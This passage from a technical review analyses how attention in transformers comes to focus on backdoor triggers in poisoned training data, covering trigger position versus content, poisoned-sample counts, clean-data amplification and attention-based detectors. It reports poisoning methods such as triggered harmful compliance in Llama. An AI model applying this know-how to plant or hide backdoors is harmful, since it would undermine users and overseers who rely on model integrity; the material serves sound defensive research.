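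Adam only partly resembles this procedure. It went through similar stages on the synthetic data, and it also generalised worse than gradient descent on handwritten digits with added noise. But with settings close to those common in practice, the query responses to noise did not flip sign in the last stage. Li and colleagues attribute this to Adam's averaging of gradients over many steps. That averaging would also spread the effect of an occasional "cf" over later batches, so the estimate for full-sized steps is at best a rough guide to Adam.

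## Whether attention learns the trigger's content or its position

In the models described so far, "cf" has the same vector wherever it appears in a review. Real transformers also encode each token's position, because attention alone can't distinguish "dull, not good" from "good, not dull". If an attacker always puts "cf" at the start, the query-key weights can therefore give a high logit to "cf" itself or to whatever token comes first.

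A model that learned the trigger's position would attend to the first word of every review. It could still classify clean reviews correctly, because the token score would separate the trigger "cf" from an ordinary first word. But the backdoor would probably fail if the attacker put "cf" in the middle of a review at test time.

### Content and position terms in the logit

BERT adds a position vector to each word's vector, so the token at position t enters the first layer as x_t = e_t + u_t, where e_t depends on the word and u_t on the place. For a query q, the logit is then a sum:

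ℓ_t = q · e_t + q · u_t.

The first part is the content term and the second is the position term. The query also depends on a word and its position, so *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (2020) expands the full product into four terms: word-to-word, word-to-position, position-to-word and position-to-position. In the first layer, [CLS] always has the same word vector and position, so its four terms reduce to the two above.

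A gradient step adds a multiple of the token's whole vector to q, so if the trigger gains attention, the terms for its content and its position rise together. But "cf" occurs only in poisoned reviews, while every review has a first position.

Suppose each review has two words. Clean reviews are always positive and contain a relevant word, which scores +1, and a neutral word, which has a zero vector and scores 0. Either word is equally likely to come first. In a tenth of the reviews, the attacker replaces the neutral word with a trigger that scores −1 and changes the label to negative. The relevant word, the trigger and the two positions have orthogonal unit vectors, and positions don't affect scores.

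Under uniform attention, the output for a poisoned review is 0, which pushes the trigger by +0.25 and the relevant word by −0.25. The output for a clean review is 0.5, which pushes the relevant word by +0.094 and the neutral word by −0.094. Because word order varies across clean reviews, their pushes on the two positions cancel in the first step.

| First change in logit | Trigger always first | Trigger in either place equally often |
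|---|---|---|
| Trigger's content term | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| Relevant word's content term | +0.060 | +0.060 |
| First position | +0.025 | 0 |
| Second position | −0.025 | 0 |
| Trigger's lead over relevant word, trigger first | +0.015 | −0.035 |
| Trigger's lead over relevant word, trigger second | −0.085 | −0.035 |

*All changes scale with the step size.*

When the trigger always appears in the same position during training, the gap between the two position terms is twice the trigger's content term. The trigger then gets more attention than the relevant word in its training position and less in the other. When the trigger's position varies during training, the position terms cancel and the trigger gets the same attention in both positions. If the attacker spread the trigger over K positions, each position would get only 1/K of the poisoned updates, while the content term would still get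 all of them.

The early advantage of position may not last. Once attention leans toward the first position, clean reviews with the relevant word second have the higher loss, and training on them pushes attention back. The max-margin solution has no position terms. The relevant word must now lead the neutral word in both orders, so any bonus for the first position would force the relevant word's content term up by the same amount and so cancel the trigger's gain from the bonus. The smallest solution therefore has the same logits as in the four-token example, all from content. With enough training, attention in this example would focus on the trigger in either position, but a short run could stop while attention still depended on position.

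### A copying task with two solutions

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* when training leads to one rule or the other. They use "trigger" for a token that prompts the model to copy something. This token has nothing to do with an attack, so "cue" is a clearer name here.

Each training sequence has m irrelevant tokens, the cue, an answer token, m more irrelevant tokens, and the cue again. The model must then predict the answer token. With m = 3, the cue is at positions 4 and 9, and the answer is at position 5. Two methods work on every training example. The model can use an induction head, which is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It can also use a positional shortcut. Because the two gaps are always equal in training, the answer is at position (T + 1)/2 when the second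 cue is at position T.

The model has one attention layer. Each token's vector has three blocks, which encode the token's position, its identity and the identity of the previous token. A standard transformer would need an earlier layer to supply the third block, and some do this badly. In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026), two-layer models' success on longer sequences of a similar task ranged from 0.26 to 0.84, depending on how they encoded position.

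Kawata and colleagues start with all weights at zero and take one gradient step on the value matrix, then one very large step on the query-key matrix W. This simplification covers only the early phase of training. As in the earlier models that start from zero, the value matrix has to learn something before W can change. After both steps, with a single cue and a single gap length m, W contains two main links:

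- From position T to positions m + 2 and m + 3. This is the positional shortcut. (Position m + 3 is useful because its third block also identifies the answer.)
- From the cue to any token that follows the same cue. This is the induction head.

W also contains mixed links between position and content, which Kawata and colleagues leave out when they explain the result. The strength of both main links is proportional to 1/T because each token initially gets 1/T of the attention.

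Now let m vary, with probability q_m for each length. Every length needs its own positional link, and the strength of that link is roughly q_m/m. The induction link is the same for all lengths, so its contributions add up. The ratio of the strongest positional link to the induction link is

R = max_m (q_m/m) / Σ_m (q_m/m),

which Kawata and colleagues call the max-sum ratio. A low value means that the training distances are diverse. The formula gives these values:

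| Gap lengths in training | R |
|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 |
| 3 to 8, equally often | 0.27 |
| 13 to 18, equally often | 0.20 |
| 3 to 8, in proportion to length | 0.17 |

Longer gaps lower R even when the number of different lengths stays the same, because the shortest one no longer dominates.

The result also depends on the number of different cues, C, because each cue needs its own induction link, which gets only 1/C of the updates, while all the cues share the positional links. The theorem's thresholds for R are therefore of order 1/C. The trained model copies correctly for every pair of gaps that fits the maximum length, whether or not the gaps are equal, if R is below the lower threshold, but it fails on at least some sequences with unequal gaps if R is above the upper one. This holds for unlimited data, and a second theorem extends it to large finite samples.

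### Tests with unequal gaps

Kawata and colleagues tested which rule a model had learned by moving the first cue and its answer while keeping the total length the same. They trained one-layer models on 8,192 sequences for each range of gap lengths between 3 and 15, and tested each model on 1,024 altered sequences. For a given shortest gap, accuracy tended to rise as the longest gap increased. With more cues, the models needed a wider range.

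The errors also matched the theory. Some models copied the token halfway along the sequence, where the answer would have been if the gaps were equal. Others copied from the earliest answer position in the training data, which has the strongest positional link. Both errors became rarer as the range widened. A three-layer transformer trained with AdamW showed the same trend but shifted more gradually from one rule to the other.

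*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in text-search models, which learn to rely on position if the relevant passage tends to appear in the same part of the training documents.

For backdoors, the copying result suggests that varying a trigger's position favours learning its content, and that using several triggers in one position favours learning the position. An attacker who always starts a review with one of five strings splits the content updates five ways, but all five strings strengthen the same position term. The copying task probably overstates how strongly training favours position, though, because its positional shortcut is right for every training sequence. In a poisoned dataset, clean examples can work against the shortcut, as they do in the two-position example.

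The amount of training data can also matter. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, study an attention layer trained to imitate another layer that mixes two tokens partly by content and partly by position. The weights with the lowest loss use position when there are few training examples relative to the dimension of the vectors, and content once that ratio passes a threshold. A handful of poisoned reviews could therefore favour a positional rule, but the result only identifies the best weights. From random starting weights, gradient descent sometimes reached the positional solution, sometimes reached the content-based one, and sometimes got stuck elsewhere.

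### Moving the trigger after training

Researchers can test a backdoor after training by moving its trigger. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned the language model FLAN-T5 on film reviews after inserting a trigger phrase into 5% of the positive ones, without changing their labels. The table gives the attack success rate for each combination of trigger positions. For a model fine-tuned without poisoning, the rate was about 10% with the trigger at the end.

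| Place in training | Tested at end | Tested at start | Tested at random place | Tested after tenth word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99% | 68% | 35% | 42% |
| Start | 92% | 93% | 44% | 47% |
| Random | 70% | 69% | 64% | 67% |
| After tenth word | 97% | 96% | 83% | 85% |

The third row looks like content matching, since success hardly depends on where the trigger appears at test time. Success is also lower than for backdoors trained and tested at the same fixed position, as one would expect if the trigger got no help from position. The first row suggests that a backdoor trained with the trigger at the end depends partly on position. But the last row doesn't fit a positional rule, because a trigger trained after the tenth word worked better at the start and end than in its training position.

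Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the phrase reads as a non sequitur in the middle of a text. The words next to it may matter too. The question to the model came straight after the review, so a trigger at the end was always followed by the same words. Attack success alone can't distinguish these influences from the effect of a position term in the attention logit.

In images, how well a trigger transfers to other positions depends on its strength. In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) poisoned a vision transformer with a trigger in the central patch, then tested it in each of the 196 patches. A faint pattern added to the pixels succeeded 80% of the time on average, and a strong one that replaced the patch succeeded 99% of the time. Both were much less effective in the corners. In small convolutional networks, which have no attention, the average success rate was about 10%.

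The effect of trigger strength fits the split of the logit into content and position terms. For the same training signal, doubling the length of the trigger's vector makes its content term grow four times as fast and leaves the position terms unchanged. The results also show some effect of position. After training in the top-left corner, the faint trigger worked well only in the same row and column. A position term would produce this pattern if those patches had similar position vectors. Alternating the trigger between two inner positions during training raised average success by about ten points, but using two opposite corners did not help.

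Some patch triggers transfer less well to other positions. The same paper also tested a version of BadNets, an early attack that stamps a fixed pattern on images. On four datasets, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time when the trigger was in the position used in training, but only 1–15% of the time on average across all patch positions.

### Relative positions

Kawata and colleagues' proof covers only absolute positions, such as "fifth token". Many current language models use rotary embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the query and key by angles that depend on their positions. Position then affects the logit only through the distance between the two tokens. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classes RoPE as a multiplicative encoding rather than an additive one. With RoPE, the logit is not an exact sum of a content term and a position term, but *Computation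 Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) finds that it is approximately such a sum.

With relative positions, a positional shortcut can work at lengths not seen in training, because a trigger that is always three tokens before the end of a prompt stays the same distance from the last position however long the prompt is. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), models with RoPE learned to select a token a fixed number of places back, and their accuracy fell only slowly on longer inputs.

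Some models apply the rotation that encodes position to only part of each query and key, so the two parts can be measured separately. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) does this for an attention head that helps match closing brackets to opening ones. The head's highest attention weight fell on the matching bracket in 17.6% of cases, compared with 15.3% using only the unrotated part and 0.04% using only the rotated part. Replacing the key at the matching bracket with one from a different type of bracket in the same position cut the attention there by about two thirds. Running the same two tests on a backdoored model would show whether a head finds the trigger by content or by position.

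### Input length as a trigger

A backdoor can also work without a trigger word. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained language models to give the attacker's output when an input is long, regardless of its content. To test which aspect of length mattered, they gave one of these models, a version of Gemma 3 with RoPE, short inputs and changed only how the model received them.

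| Change to short inputs | Share given the attacker's label |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| All position numbers shifted equally | 24% |
| Spacing between positions doubled | 82% |
| Spacing between positions tripled | 100% |

The first figure is roughly the rate at which the label occurs naturally. In a separate test, adding padding that attention ignores also had no effect. So the backdoor depended on the distances between the tokens that attention could use, not on their absolute positions or the physical length of the input. Testing a clean model with the same stretched spacing would be a useful control, because unfamiliar distances might change its predictions too.

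Wen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell long inputs from short ones using the model's internal vectors. It was perfectly accurate at every layer of the backdoored model. In a clean model, it did equally well in the early layers but somewhat worse by the last. Fine-tuning had apparently preserved a positional signal that the ordinary task didn't need. These results don't show that attention selected a particular token, since length can affect how attention is distributed over the whole input.

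Length is a less precise trigger than a word. Inputs slightly shorter than the threshold sometimes activated the backdoor, probably because RoPE represents neighbouring positions similarly. When Wen and colleagues trained a model to respond only if an input was long and also began with "cf", it also responded to "cf" in inputs that were too short. They attribute this to "cf" being a much more distinct signal than length.

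## How quickly models learn poisoned examples

Few researchers have measured attention while a backdoor forms. Most have recorded things that are easier to measure, such as the loss on poisoned examples, the movement of the trigger's embedding or the number of poisoned examples a model needs. These measurements test parts of the theory, but only a few give direct evidence about the query-key weights.

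### Loss curves in image models

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and recorded the average training loss on poisoned and clean images separately. For all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few epochs, and for six it was almost zero on poisoned images after two epochs. This loss fell fastest for the attacks with the highest success rates, and raising the poisoning rate made it fall faster. Li and colleagues attribute the faster drop to the poisoned task being easier, since a trigger is one simple pattern that always goes with the same label, while some clean photographs take many epochs to learn.

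One defence exploits the fact that models learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. Early in training, whenever an example's loss drops below 0.5, the method reverses the gradient to raise it again. The loss on poisoned images tends to fall below the threshold anyway, so the defender sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and later trains the model to unlearn them. This worked even when half of the data were poisoned.

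In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues also found that loss fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones in most of their CIFAR-10 runs. With the BadNets patch trigger, however, the poisoned loss sometimes fell more slowly, even though the finished backdoor had a high attack success rate. They suspect the cause is data augmentation, which randomly alters training images and may destroy a small patch. Li and colleagues' 2021 results fit this explanation, since they trained without augmentation and BadNets was among their six fastest attacks.

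The poisoning rate matters too. Wu and colleagues tested the 2021 defence against a clean-label attack at two rates. All 500 of the images it set aside were poisoned when the rate was 10%, but none were when it was 5%.

Wu and colleagues also found that gradients from poisoned images were larger than those from clean images and more similar to one another, especially early in training. The one-layer theory predicts both effects, since the model initially gets the poisoned examples wrong and they all contain the same trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, however, there were too few poisoned images for their combined gradient to dominate the updates.

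These loss curves come from a WideResNet-16-1 in 2021 and a PreAct-ResNet18 in BackdoorBench. Both are convolutional networks without attention, so the curves can't show how attention learns a trigger.

### How far trigger embeddings move

In a language model, a trigger word has its own embedding, which researchers can track during training. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with 10% of the examples poisoned. They measured how far embeddings moved from their starting values over roughly the first 250 steps. Trigger tokens moved further on average than other tokens in all four attacks they tried. Two attacks inserted rare words or a fixed sentence. The other two rewrote the text in a particular style or sentence structure, so for these they counted conjunctions and punctuation marks as the trigger tokens.

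The size of the gap depended on which weights were trained. With rare words as triggers, it was almost 0.1 when only the embeddings were trained and about 0.01 when the whole model was. So in ordinary fine-tuning, much of the trigger learning seems to happen in other layers.

The trigger's frequency may explain part of the gap. A token's embedding gets a gradient only when the token appears in the batch. With batches of 32, a trigger in 10% of the examples appears in 97% of batches. Most of BERT's 30,522 tokens are rare or absent in film reviews. If the average for other tokens covers the whole vocabulary, a fairer comparison would use clean words as common as the trigger.

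The trigger's embedding affects both its attention logit and its token score, so the distance the embedding moves doesn't show which of the two changed. To separate them, a researcher could multiply each saved embedding by the query-key and value matrices from the same training step.

Jiang and colleagues then replaced the entries that had changed most in suspicious embeddings with those of the padding token, which carries no content, and fine-tuned the model on a little clean data. The success rate of attacks that used inserted words or sentences as triggers dropped below 10% on three datasets. This suggests that the backdoors depended on the trigger's embedding, although the fine-tuning probably contributed to the drop.

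### One token and low-rank fine-tuning

Many developers now fine-tune language models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is the dimension they share.

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, inserted a single date at a random place in every training text of one class and left the labels alone. After fine-tuning with rank 64, they put such a date into all 25,000 test texts:

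| Training data | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Dates in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

This clean-label attack has a far higher poisoning rate than the earlier examples. Every text in the class contained a date, so the date predicted the label perfectly, and using it helped the model classify the training texts even though their labels were correct.

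Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted one token into half of the samples and fine-tuned a model with 22 million parameters. As the rank of the fine-tuning correction rose, the model relied more on the token, and its accuracy improved on test texts that contained the token but stayed mostly flat on clean ones. When the insertions made up 10% of each affected text, a higher rank made the model rely less on them, and the gap between the two accuracies generally narrowed. The researchers suggest that a larger correction has room for the text's real features as well as the shortcut.

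*TokenScanner* (2026) gives a reason LoRA might pick up a recurring trigger in text-to-image models. The gradient for a key or value projection is the outer product of an error signal and the token's vector, so examples that share a trigger keep adding to the same direction. The query-key matrix of the one-layer model grew in the same way. But the argument applies equally to keys and values, so it doesn't predict whether the trigger first gains attention or a stronger effect on the output.

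### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

The poisoning rate does not reliably predict how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a large language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which random tokens followed a trigger. A working backdoor makes the model write gibberish after the trigger, which raises perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is.

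The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, where an increase of 50 already indicates noticeably damaged text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training across model sizes, particularly with 500 poisoned documents. At those points, each model had read about the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

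Souly and colleagues got similar results when they resumed training of Pythia-6.9B with a trigger that switches its output from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and attack success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

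This may be consistent with the one-layer theory, in which the push on the trigger's logit at each step is proportional to β and a rarer trigger has to be stronger, because a larger training set also means more steps. If a model reads its data once, with the batch size and step size fixed, the total push on the trigger's logit is roughly proportional to β times the number of steps, and therefore to the number of poisoned documents. Clean documents do little to undo this push if they never contain the trigger. This argument is rough because it ignores how the push changes as the model learns.

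The distribution of poisoned examples across batches had a smaller effect. When they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch, the model had to see more of them before the attack worked. Souly and colleagues hypothesise that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Sign gradient descent, the simplified stand-in for Adam, would produce this effect because extra copies of the trigger in a batch don't make its steps larger, as they would under plain gradient descent.

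These experiments provide little evidence about attention. In the gibberish attack, the first random token comes directly after the trigger, so the model predicts it from the trigger's last position. Each later token follows other gibberish, which may be enough for the model to continue it. The model could therefore learn the attack without later positions attending much to the trigger.

Backdoors can also fade with clean training. After Souly and colleagues stopped adding poisoned examples to the German-switching runs, attack success fell slowly over at least 1,700 more steps. The rate of decline varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the batches, but with only three such runs they drew no conclusion about the cause.

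### When clean examples strengthen the poison

Extra clean data made little difference to those attacks. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where a backdoor formed only after they added clean data.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contain no German, but a model's outputs can carry traces of its habits, and a second model with the same starting weights may pick these up in training. This effect is called subliminal learning. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the same 5,000 lists were mixed with 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users, the model trained on the mixture answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael,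 and none if it didn't.

Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so more training does not explain the change. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time. The German answers also disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the training prompts.

The same effect occurred without subliminal learning. Qwen3-8B learned to use outdated 19th-century names for birds when the user was Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with modern names for other users raised the share of answers in a 19th-century persona from 8.1% to 71.9% on test questions that were not about birds.

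The poisoned examples for a small image classifier were 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white corner patch and the label 7. Without clean digits from 0 to 4 in the training set, the patch made the classifier label only 9.8% of the test digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7s. With 9,000 of these clean digits, the share rose to 60.5%. The patch nearly always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the clean data. So in this case the clean examples extended an existing backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

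Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model that has two input features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger. Let θ be the strength of the trait, here speaking German, in the poisoned examples. The fitted model assigns a part b_task of it to the task and a part b_trig to the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, fitting minimises on average

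n_p (θ − b_task − b_trig)² + q n_c b_task² + a b_task² + c b_trig².

The first term is the error on poisoned examples, where the task and the trigger always occur together. The second is the error on clean examples, which contain the task but neither the trigger nor the trait. The number q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms penalise large changes to the original model. A network represents the whole task much more strongly than one name, so a given effect needs a smaller change if it comes from the task. That makes a much smaller than c. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the trigger's share of the trait:

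b_trig / θ = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)).

With q = 1 and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500 from the paper, the shares are:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Assigned to task | Assigned to trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

*The shares add up to less than 1 because the penalty keeps the model from fitting the trait completely.*

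The test questions mention Michael but don't ask for numbers, so only the trigger's share affects the answers. With poisoned data alone, the trait could go with either the task or the name, and the penalty favours the task. Clean lists rule out the task, but general instruction data don't, because they contain no number lists. In the experiment, general instruction data left the rate of German answers at 0%. The last row is consistent with another result, in which Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists regardless of the number of clean lists.

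A similar competition occurs in the one-layer attention model when its output vector is trainable. The ratio of a to c in the regression corresponds to a trigger strength α of about 0.18. If every sequence is poisoned, the first step gives both the relevant token and the trigger scores that favour the attacker's label, but the relevant token gets 97% of the total. In a four-token sequence, the trigger's score then favours the attacker's label less than the average score does, so the next step lowers the trigger's attention logit. If most sequences are clean, the relevant token's score favours the true class instead, and the trigger's logit rises. Contrast with clean sequences can therefore reverse the direction in which attention to the trigger moves, at least in this simple model.

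Clarke and colleagues compared the vectors at the last token of the prompt before and after training, but did not measure attention. In the model trained on the mixture, the name Michael, unlike other names, shifted this vector strongly in the same direction as an instruction to answer in German. In a model trained on poisoned lists alone, the shift was small for every name. The name comes earlier in the prompt, so attention must have carried its influence to the last token. But the attention weights on the name may not have grown, because a change in its value vector could have the same effect.

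The regression leaves some results unexplained. Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. Gemma never answered in German when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, but did so 88–98% of the time when trained on the same data with AdamW, a variant of Adam. With only 500 poisoned lists, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned list.

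Most poisoned datasets already provide this contrast. In the film-review example, hundreds of negative reviews without "cf" keep their correct labels, so the model can't learn to give the attacker's label to negative reviews in general. Ordinary web text may provide the same contrast for the gibberish attack, which would help explain why adding more clean text made so little difference there.

### Attention to a trigger during training

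*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks attention while a backdoor forms in text encoders, the parts of models such as CLIP that turn captions into vectors that can be compared with those of images. The attacker in this study controls the training loss as well as the data. One part of the loss pulls the vector of any caption with the trigger toward a chosen target, and another keeps clean captions close to their original vectors.

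In a clean encoder, most attention goes to a special token that marks the beginning of the text. As the backdoor loss fell, attention in triggered captions gradually moved from this token to the trigger. At almost the same time, the vectors of all the tokens in those captions became more alike. Wang and colleagues link the two changes, reasoning that tokens that all attend mainly to the trigger take in mostly the same content.

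This is the most direct evidence that attention moves to a trigger while the model learns the backdoor, but it doesn't show whether the trigger's score changes before its attention weight, as the theories of joint training predict. Wang and colleagues averaged attention over all layers and heads, so they could have missed an early shift in a few heads. They also rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, which hides how large each change was. The experiment also doesn't test a rare trigger in ordinary poisoned data, because the loss has a separate term for triggered captions.

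*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) compares attention before and after a defence that adds the defender's own trigger, then trains the model to ignore both that trigger and the attacker's. In Llama2-7B, the average attention weight on "cf" was 0.37 before the defence and 0.28 after it. Qwen3-8B showed a smaller drop, with 0.48 before and 0.43 after. These snapshots from different stages of training show that attention to a trigger can decline, but not how it first arose.

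No published study appears to have tracked individual heads' attention to a trigger across the checkpoints of a language model trained on poisoned data. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked ordinary attention patterns in individual heads across ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. One of these patterns was that of the induction head, the content-based solution to the copying task. Xu gave each checkpoint 2,000 artificial sequences in which a random pair of tokens occurred once and the first token of the pair appeared again at the end. For each head, Xu divided the attention on the pair's second token by a baseline for the other tokens, and counted the head as an induction head if this ratio was at least 50.

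Induction heads formed within about the first 2% of training. Heads that attend mainly to the first token, whatever it is, became common later. In OLMo 1B, their share rose from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at the next checkpoint, at 264 billion. A backdoor study would therefore need a clean model at the same stage of training as a control, or researchers might mistake this general change for an effect of the trigger. It would also need closely spaced checkpoints, since such a large gap could hide the order in which attention, token scores and attack success changed.

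The heads involved changed as well. Xu compared the set of induction heads when the pattern first formed with the final set and found that, of all the heads in the two sets, only about a third were in both. Some of the early heads came to attend to the first token instead, and removing them then no longer harmed the model's copying. Others came to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and the model still depended on them even though they no longer passed the test for induction heads. If heads that attend to a trigger change in the same way, a study of only the finished model would miss some of the heads that first learned to attend to it. To find them, researchers would have to screen every head at every checkpoint and remove those that pass the screen to see whether attack success falls.

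## Where attention goes in finished backdoored models

Researchers have inspected attention in finished backdoored models since 2021, which is much easier than following it through training. In BERT-type classifiers, they found heads, mostly in the later layers, whose attention shifts sharply to the trigger. However, a 2026 study of generative models found that the words of the prompt hardly attend to the trigger. These findings conflict partly because the studies measured different positions, layers and heads.

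### [CLS] and the trigger "uw"

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, built a backdoor into BERT without labels. When a text contained a trigger, training pushed the final vector of [CLS] toward a fixed vector. A classifier trained on top of this model would tend to give all texts with that trigger the same label. Another part of the loss kept the vectors of clean texts close to those of the original model.

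They inserted the trigger "uw" into "I love the movie" and mapped the attention in each layer. BERT splits "uw" into two tokens, "u" and "##w". In a clean model, [CLS] attended very little to either. In the backdoored model, it attended strongly to "u" in layers 7 to 12 but only weakly to "##w". Yet "u" alone never activated the backdoor, however many times they inserted it. In the first three layers "u" attended to "##w", so the model probably combined the two tokens early, and [CLS] later read the result from the position of "u".

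The maps combine all the heads in a layer and come from a few example sentences. Shen and colleagues also swapped parts between the clean and backdoored models and ran 200 triggered texts through the hybrids. The backdoored transformer layers produced the attacker's vector even with clean embeddings, but the clean layers did not produce it with backdoored embeddings. This result is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding that overwriting a trigger's embedding disables many backdoors, because the later layers can still recognise "uw" from its clean embedding.

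Shen and colleagues conclude that manipulated attention is the main cause of the attack's success. The swap isn't enough to show this, because it exchanges the value matrices and feed-forward layers as well as the query-key weights.

### Heads that turn to the trigger

*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) compared many clean and backdoored sentiment classifiers, each with 12 layers of 8 heads. The triggers were characters, words (such as "entirely") or phrases. The researchers first looked for heads in which a large share of positions gave their highest attention weight to the same token. They then inserted the trigger and checked whether this focus moved to it.

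| Focus of the head on clean text | Backdoored models with at least one such shift | Clean models with at least one such shift |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly positive or negative word | 74–82% | 5–16% |
| Punctuation or special token | 80–93% | 0–1% |
| Any other word | 81–91% | 12–28% |

*Ranges cover four sets of reviews.*

On IMDB film reviews, the average backdoored model had about 47 heads that normally focused on punctuation or special tokens, and 14 of them shifted their focus to the trigger. It had only seven heads that normally focused on sentiment words, and five of those shifted. The heads that shifted were mostly in the last three layers, although heads that focus on punctuation occur throughout BERT.

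This test records where the highest attention weight falls but not how high it is. In a 200-token review, the highest weight could be only 0.02. However, the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, fell in the shifting heads, so their attention became more concentrated.

*Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), a second paper from the same group, used a simpler test. It counted the heads in which a large share of positions attended most to the trigger, regardless of where they attended on clean text, so the study could include vision transformers, whose trigger was a small pattern stamped on the image.

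| Data | Backdoored models with such heads | Clean models with such heads | Heads per backdoored model | Heads per clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (text) | 92% | 8% | 13.2 | 0.2 |
| Yelp (text) | 92% | 3% | 16.6 | 0.1 |
| SST-2 (text) | 75% | 10% | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| MNIST (images) | 96% | 64% | 21.8 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 99% | 18% | 8.0 | 0.2 |

Nearly two thirds of the clean MNIST models had at least one head that focused on the trigger. A pattern stamped on a plain background may draw attention in any model. The number of such heads distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones better than whether a model has any. A backdoor can also work without any head that passes this test. On SST-2, a quarter of the backdoored models had none, even though their attack success rate was almost 100%.

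Lyu and colleagues also inserted random words or patterns that were not triggers. In backdoored models, the average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to rose sharply with the real trigger but not with these substitutes. They interpret the rise as a wider flow of information across the input. The rise may simply reflect attention concentrating on the trigger, since most positions in a text are far from any one token.

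### How much attention the trigger gets

Neither of those tests measures the size of the attention weight. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, measured it in sentiment classifiers by averaging the weight a token receives from every position in the text. They counted a trigger of several tokens as one token.

| Token | Clean model, all heads | Backdoored model, all heads | Clean model, top 1% of heads | Backdoored model, top 1% of heads |
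|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.890 |
| Other tokens in the same text | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

The average attention per token is one divided by the length of the text, so 0.04 is the average for a text of about 25 tokens. A clean model therefore gives the trigger about the same attention as any other token, and a backdoored model gives it three times as much. The standard deviation across the backdoored heads was 0.172, larger than their average, which means a few heads account for much of the increase.

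Choosing the top 1% of heads makes the figures look more extreme, because any model will have some heads that attend strongly to a given token. The clean model's 0.210 shows the size of this effect, and the backdoored model's 0.890 is far above it.

In the thesis that restates these studies, Lyu also plots the average attention to [CLS] and to separators for several attacks. Clean and backdoored models look much alike in these plots, so a researcher who doesn't know the trigger could easily miss the change. To get around this, the detector in the first 2022 paper tries 5,486 neutral words and checks whether any of them both changes the model's answers and draws attention. It classified 94–97% of models correctly in that paper, but 50–67% in the 2023 paper. Lyu and colleagues point out that it cannot find rare or complex triggers that are missing from the list.

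### Rewarding attention to the trigger

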